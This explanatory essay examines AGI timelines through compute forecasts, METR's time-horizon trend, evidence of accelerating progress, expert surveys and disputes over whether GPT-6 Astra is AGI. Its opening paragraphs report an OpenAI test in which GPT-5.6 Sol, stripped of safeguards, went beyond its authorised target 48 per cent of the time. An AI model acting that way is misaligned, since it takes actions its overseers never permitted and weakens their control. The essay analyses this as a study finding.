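Zhao and colleagues also discussed a fourth characteristic, alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents alignment mainly as a reason to trust the model with work. One of its tests measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. Without the released product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

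This depends partly on intelligence. Instructions leave a lot unsaid, and a system that can't work out what people mean will do badly at most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues give points for understanding what other people believe, and a system loses points for memory if it makes things up. But a model that knows where its permission ends and carries on anyway is just as intelligent, though less useful and more dangerous. It isn't clear from OpenAI's figures whether Sol misunderstood its limits or ignored them. To find out, the testers could ask a model to state the limits of its task before it starts.

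Willingness to stay within limits therefore doesn't belong on a list of what makes a system general, but it is related to the other items. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's reasoning in a form that ARC Prize calls "opaque", so memory that helps a model can also be impossible for outsiders to inspect. Continual learning would be a bigger problem, because a model that keeps changing after its release may stop behaving as it did when its developers tested it.

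## What the claim implies for when AGI arrives

If a general system also needs lasting memory, or something nobody has thought of yet, extending the growth of scale, multimodality and reasoning won't give a date for AGI. Forecasters who differ by decades often accept the same recent data but disagree about which version of the claim is true:

| If | AGI's date depends on | Evidence that would favour this view |
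|---|---|---|
| The three ingredients are enough | How fast they grow | Models improve at messy, unfamiliar work about as fast as they do on tests |
| Another ingredient is missing | When someone discovers it | Test scores keep rising, but models stay poor at jobs that take months to learn |
| Scale is necessary and meets a limit | How far better methods can make up for missing compute | Models improve more slowly once training compute stops growing |

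More than one row can be true at once. For example, compute could stop growing while an ingredient is still missing, which would put AGI furthest away. Multimodality rarely appears in forecasts because it has no obvious unit of measurement, so most forecasters extrapolate either compute or the difficulty of the tasks that models can do.

### Forecasting from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based the estimate on comparisons with biology, which she called biological anchors.

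They started from an estimate by a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith, that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Chinchilla's training used more than half that many in 2022 without producing anything like an adult mind. Cotra had given this anchor only 5 per cent weight, because machines learn much less from each example than children do. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution at roughly 10⁴¹ operations.

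Most of the weight went to estimates in between, for a machine that does about as much work per second as a brain but learns like a neural network. In simplified form, the compute is

$$C = F \times n \times h$$

where F is the number of operations the machine does per second of thinking, n is the number of training examples, and h is how many seconds it thinks before it finds out how well it did. In round numbers, F is 10¹⁶ and n is 10¹⁴. If feedback comes every second, training takes 10³⁰ operations. If it comes every 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), training takes 10³³, and if it comes every million seconds (12 days), 10³⁶.

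To turn these figures into dates, Cotra assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and double that spending every two years. A dollar would buy twice as many operations every two and a half years, and better methods would halve the compute needed about as often. On these assumptions, a developer could afford a training run in 2025 equivalent to about 10²⁷ operations with 2020 methods, and that amount would grow about 2.5-fold a year. It would reach the three figures in about 2033, 2040 and 2048. Cotra also included the evolution anchor and a ceiling on spending, and arrived at a median of about 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved the median to 2040.

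Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a machine needn't use compute the way a brain does, so the amount a brain uses is weak evidence of how much a machine will need. Synapses are also hard to convert into parameters, which supports his objection.

Even someone who accepts the anchors has to correct Cotra's assumption about how quickly training methods improve. Cotra's guess about compute was good. By that guess, $1 billion in 2025 would have bought about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 that year. But Cotra's guess about methods implies only a fivefold gain in efficiency between 2020 and 2026. At the more recent estimate of three to four times a year, the gain would be 700-fold to 4,000-fold. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic's ceiling for most of its 2026 models, would then be equivalent to one trained with roughly 10²⁹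 operations using 2020 methods. That is not far below the 10³⁰ anchor for a machine that gets feedback every second.

### How long compute can keep growing

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest training run so far. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the company's Aidan Clark as saying that the run used more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas. If each processor did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 100 days, the total was about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. If compute kept growing 4.5 times a year, the largest runs would pass 10²⁹ operations in late 2029.

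In August 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030 before it hit various limits:

| Limit | Largest possible run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

Power is the first limit, because a training run of that size needs several gigawatts for months, about the output of several nuclear reactors, and new power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Chip supply depends on how quickly manufacturers can add capacity for fast memory and for packaging, the step that joins memory and processors.

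The data limit depends partly on multimodality. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. To scale further, developers have to repeat the text, add images and video, or train on text generated by other models.

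The growth in cost may be harder to sustain than any of these. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would exceed $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a run would cost $14 billion in 2030 and over $1 trillion in 2035. No company could pay that unless AI already brought in enormous revenue, so growth in compute will probably slow in the early 2030s. If the three ingredients suffice, AGI is therefore more likely to arrive in the next several years than in any later period of the same length.

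Better methods could keep progress going after growth in compute slows. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many new methods depend on larger training runs. If so, efficiency improvements would slow too.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR's forecasts start from what models can do. It rates a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which mainly involve programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which in one form is

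$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 2-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 32-hour one. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, not by how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

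Using its original tasks, METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

These doubling times imply very different forecasts. A seven-month doubling multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and a 3.6-month doubling multiplies it by 10. Going from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 takes between five and six doublings. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in about May 2028 at the faster rate and at the end of 2029 at the slower one.

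The faster trend has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, as Cotra acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

Horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent range from under 2 hours to over 20. In a post on the method's limits (METR, 2026), a METR researcher admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. In the January 2026 version of the test, people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had estimated the times for the rest.

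The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated it with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. By contrast, a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR used stronger experts for harder tasks and so underestimated how long those tasks take most people.

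Doubling a task's length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Leading models passed through the range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of their progress in those years was easier than it looked. This effect can't explain the short doubling time since then.

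A larger problem is that METR designed most of these tasks so that a program could check the answers, and people had to do them without knowing the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from test scores, Naam calculates that the best model of September 2026 should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. From the companies' data, Naam estimates that agents were that reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated length is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one.

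The gap is smaller at 50 per cent reliability. The 46 per cent success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours suggests a horizon of a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Part of the difference comes from whose time is measured, since OpenAI's researchers know their projects and a job that takes them three hours might take one of METR's testers much longer. Even so, a more than tenfold difference is a good reason not to read the trend as a forecast of when AI can do a whole job. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows which horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

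### Whether progress has sped up for good

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. METR's time horizons have also grown 40 per cent faster since October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On the three measures where progress sped up, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

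Several steadily steepening curves fit nearly as well, so these data can't distinguish a lasting increase in speed from continuing acceleration. The three measures also cover mostly programming and mathematics, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

The faster trend may not last. If nostalgebraist is right, each company sped up only once, when it adopted reasoning models. A commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* offers a possible explanation. Companies at first used little compute for reinforcement learning and could multiply it quickly, but once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, its share can grow only as fast as their total compute. The speedup would then have brought later progress forward by less than a year.

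The main evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports these figures and adds that the speed-up drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the data and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits them well.

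Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The report nevertheless changed some forecasts a great deal. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Even their most aggressive model had given less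 than a 4 per cent chance of an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one they infer from METR's estimates. Their surprise is a reason to revise the forecast, but the revised forecast depends heavily on one report whose best evidence is secret.

Davidson draws a weaker conclusion. Better models do more research, which produces still better models, but this loop accelerates only if each round is faster than the last with the same amount of compute. Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute didn't grow any faster, which counts against the view that extra researchers barely help without extra chips. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will cap progress at several times today's pace.

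This also affects how long it would take to find a missing ingredient, since AI could help find it. Models can already find new ideas when a program can check the result, as in the October proofs, but choosing a promising research direction takes judgement. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that need such judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If these weaknesses persist, AI will speed up testing ideas for a missing ingredient more than coming up with them.

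### What researchers and forecasters expect

In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. This means that most respondents thought current approaches lacked something AGI needs, but not that they expected AGI to arrive late, since the question didn't ask when someone might find what was missing. It is also unclear what the respondents counted as scaling up current approaches. Someone thinking mainly of larger pretraining runs could have answered "unlikely" and still expected reasoning models to do well.

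In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) when an AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could meet that goal and the institute's medians could still be right. An automated researcher needs to master only one occupation, in a field with many checkable tasks, while the institute's milestone isn't met if AI lags in even one occupation, such as negotiating treaties or directing plays. But someone who expects automated researchers in 2028 and the institute's milestone in 2050 must believe that those researchers will take about two decades to master the remaining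 occupations.

Forecasters' recent records favour earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the progress made over the next 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. On that record, an automated researcher is more likely to arrive somewhat behind these leaders' schedule than to be decades away. But 18 months of surprises, many on checkable tasks, are weaker evidence about a milestone that includes every occupation.

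### Whether AGI has already arrived

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Siegler reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote more bluntly that AGI had arrived.

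ARC Prize, whose games Astra had just mastered, declined to call the model AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collects further objections. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales points out that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence. Walsh was also confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, since Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still fails at most household chores when it controls a robot.

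Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects to the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", but what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and the phrase leaves out care and ethical judgement. "Generally smarter than humans" is also too vague unless someone specifies which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools. Johnson concludes that without a stable definition, no test score can show that Astra is AGI. The same reasoning makes it impossible to show that Astra isn't AGI, so it is more useful to check Astra against one definition at a time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has gone further than Johnson and called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

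The charter's definition is the easiest to check against real work. Brockman particularly stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a set of ordinary computer jobs, at about 40 minutes each. That is useful, but an office worker who failed at more than a quarter of such jobs would need close supervision. Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two that lead its Capabilities Index, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

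The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. Half had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. Many projects require the agent to produce and inspect images, sound or 3D models, so they test multimodality as well as reasoning.

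The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects when the index appeared. In results Anthropic released in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent. The best agent's odds of success rose 27-fold in 13 months, and another rise of that size would take its success rate to 95 per cent by the end of 2027.

The charter's standard is a system that outperforms people at "most" valuable work, but Astra, the model that Brockman associated with AGI's arrival, matched them on only about a fifth of these projects. A perfect score would be too much to expect, since a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first either. The index also leaves out physical work and jobs that require talking to the client, so it probably overstates the share of the economy's work that Astra could do.
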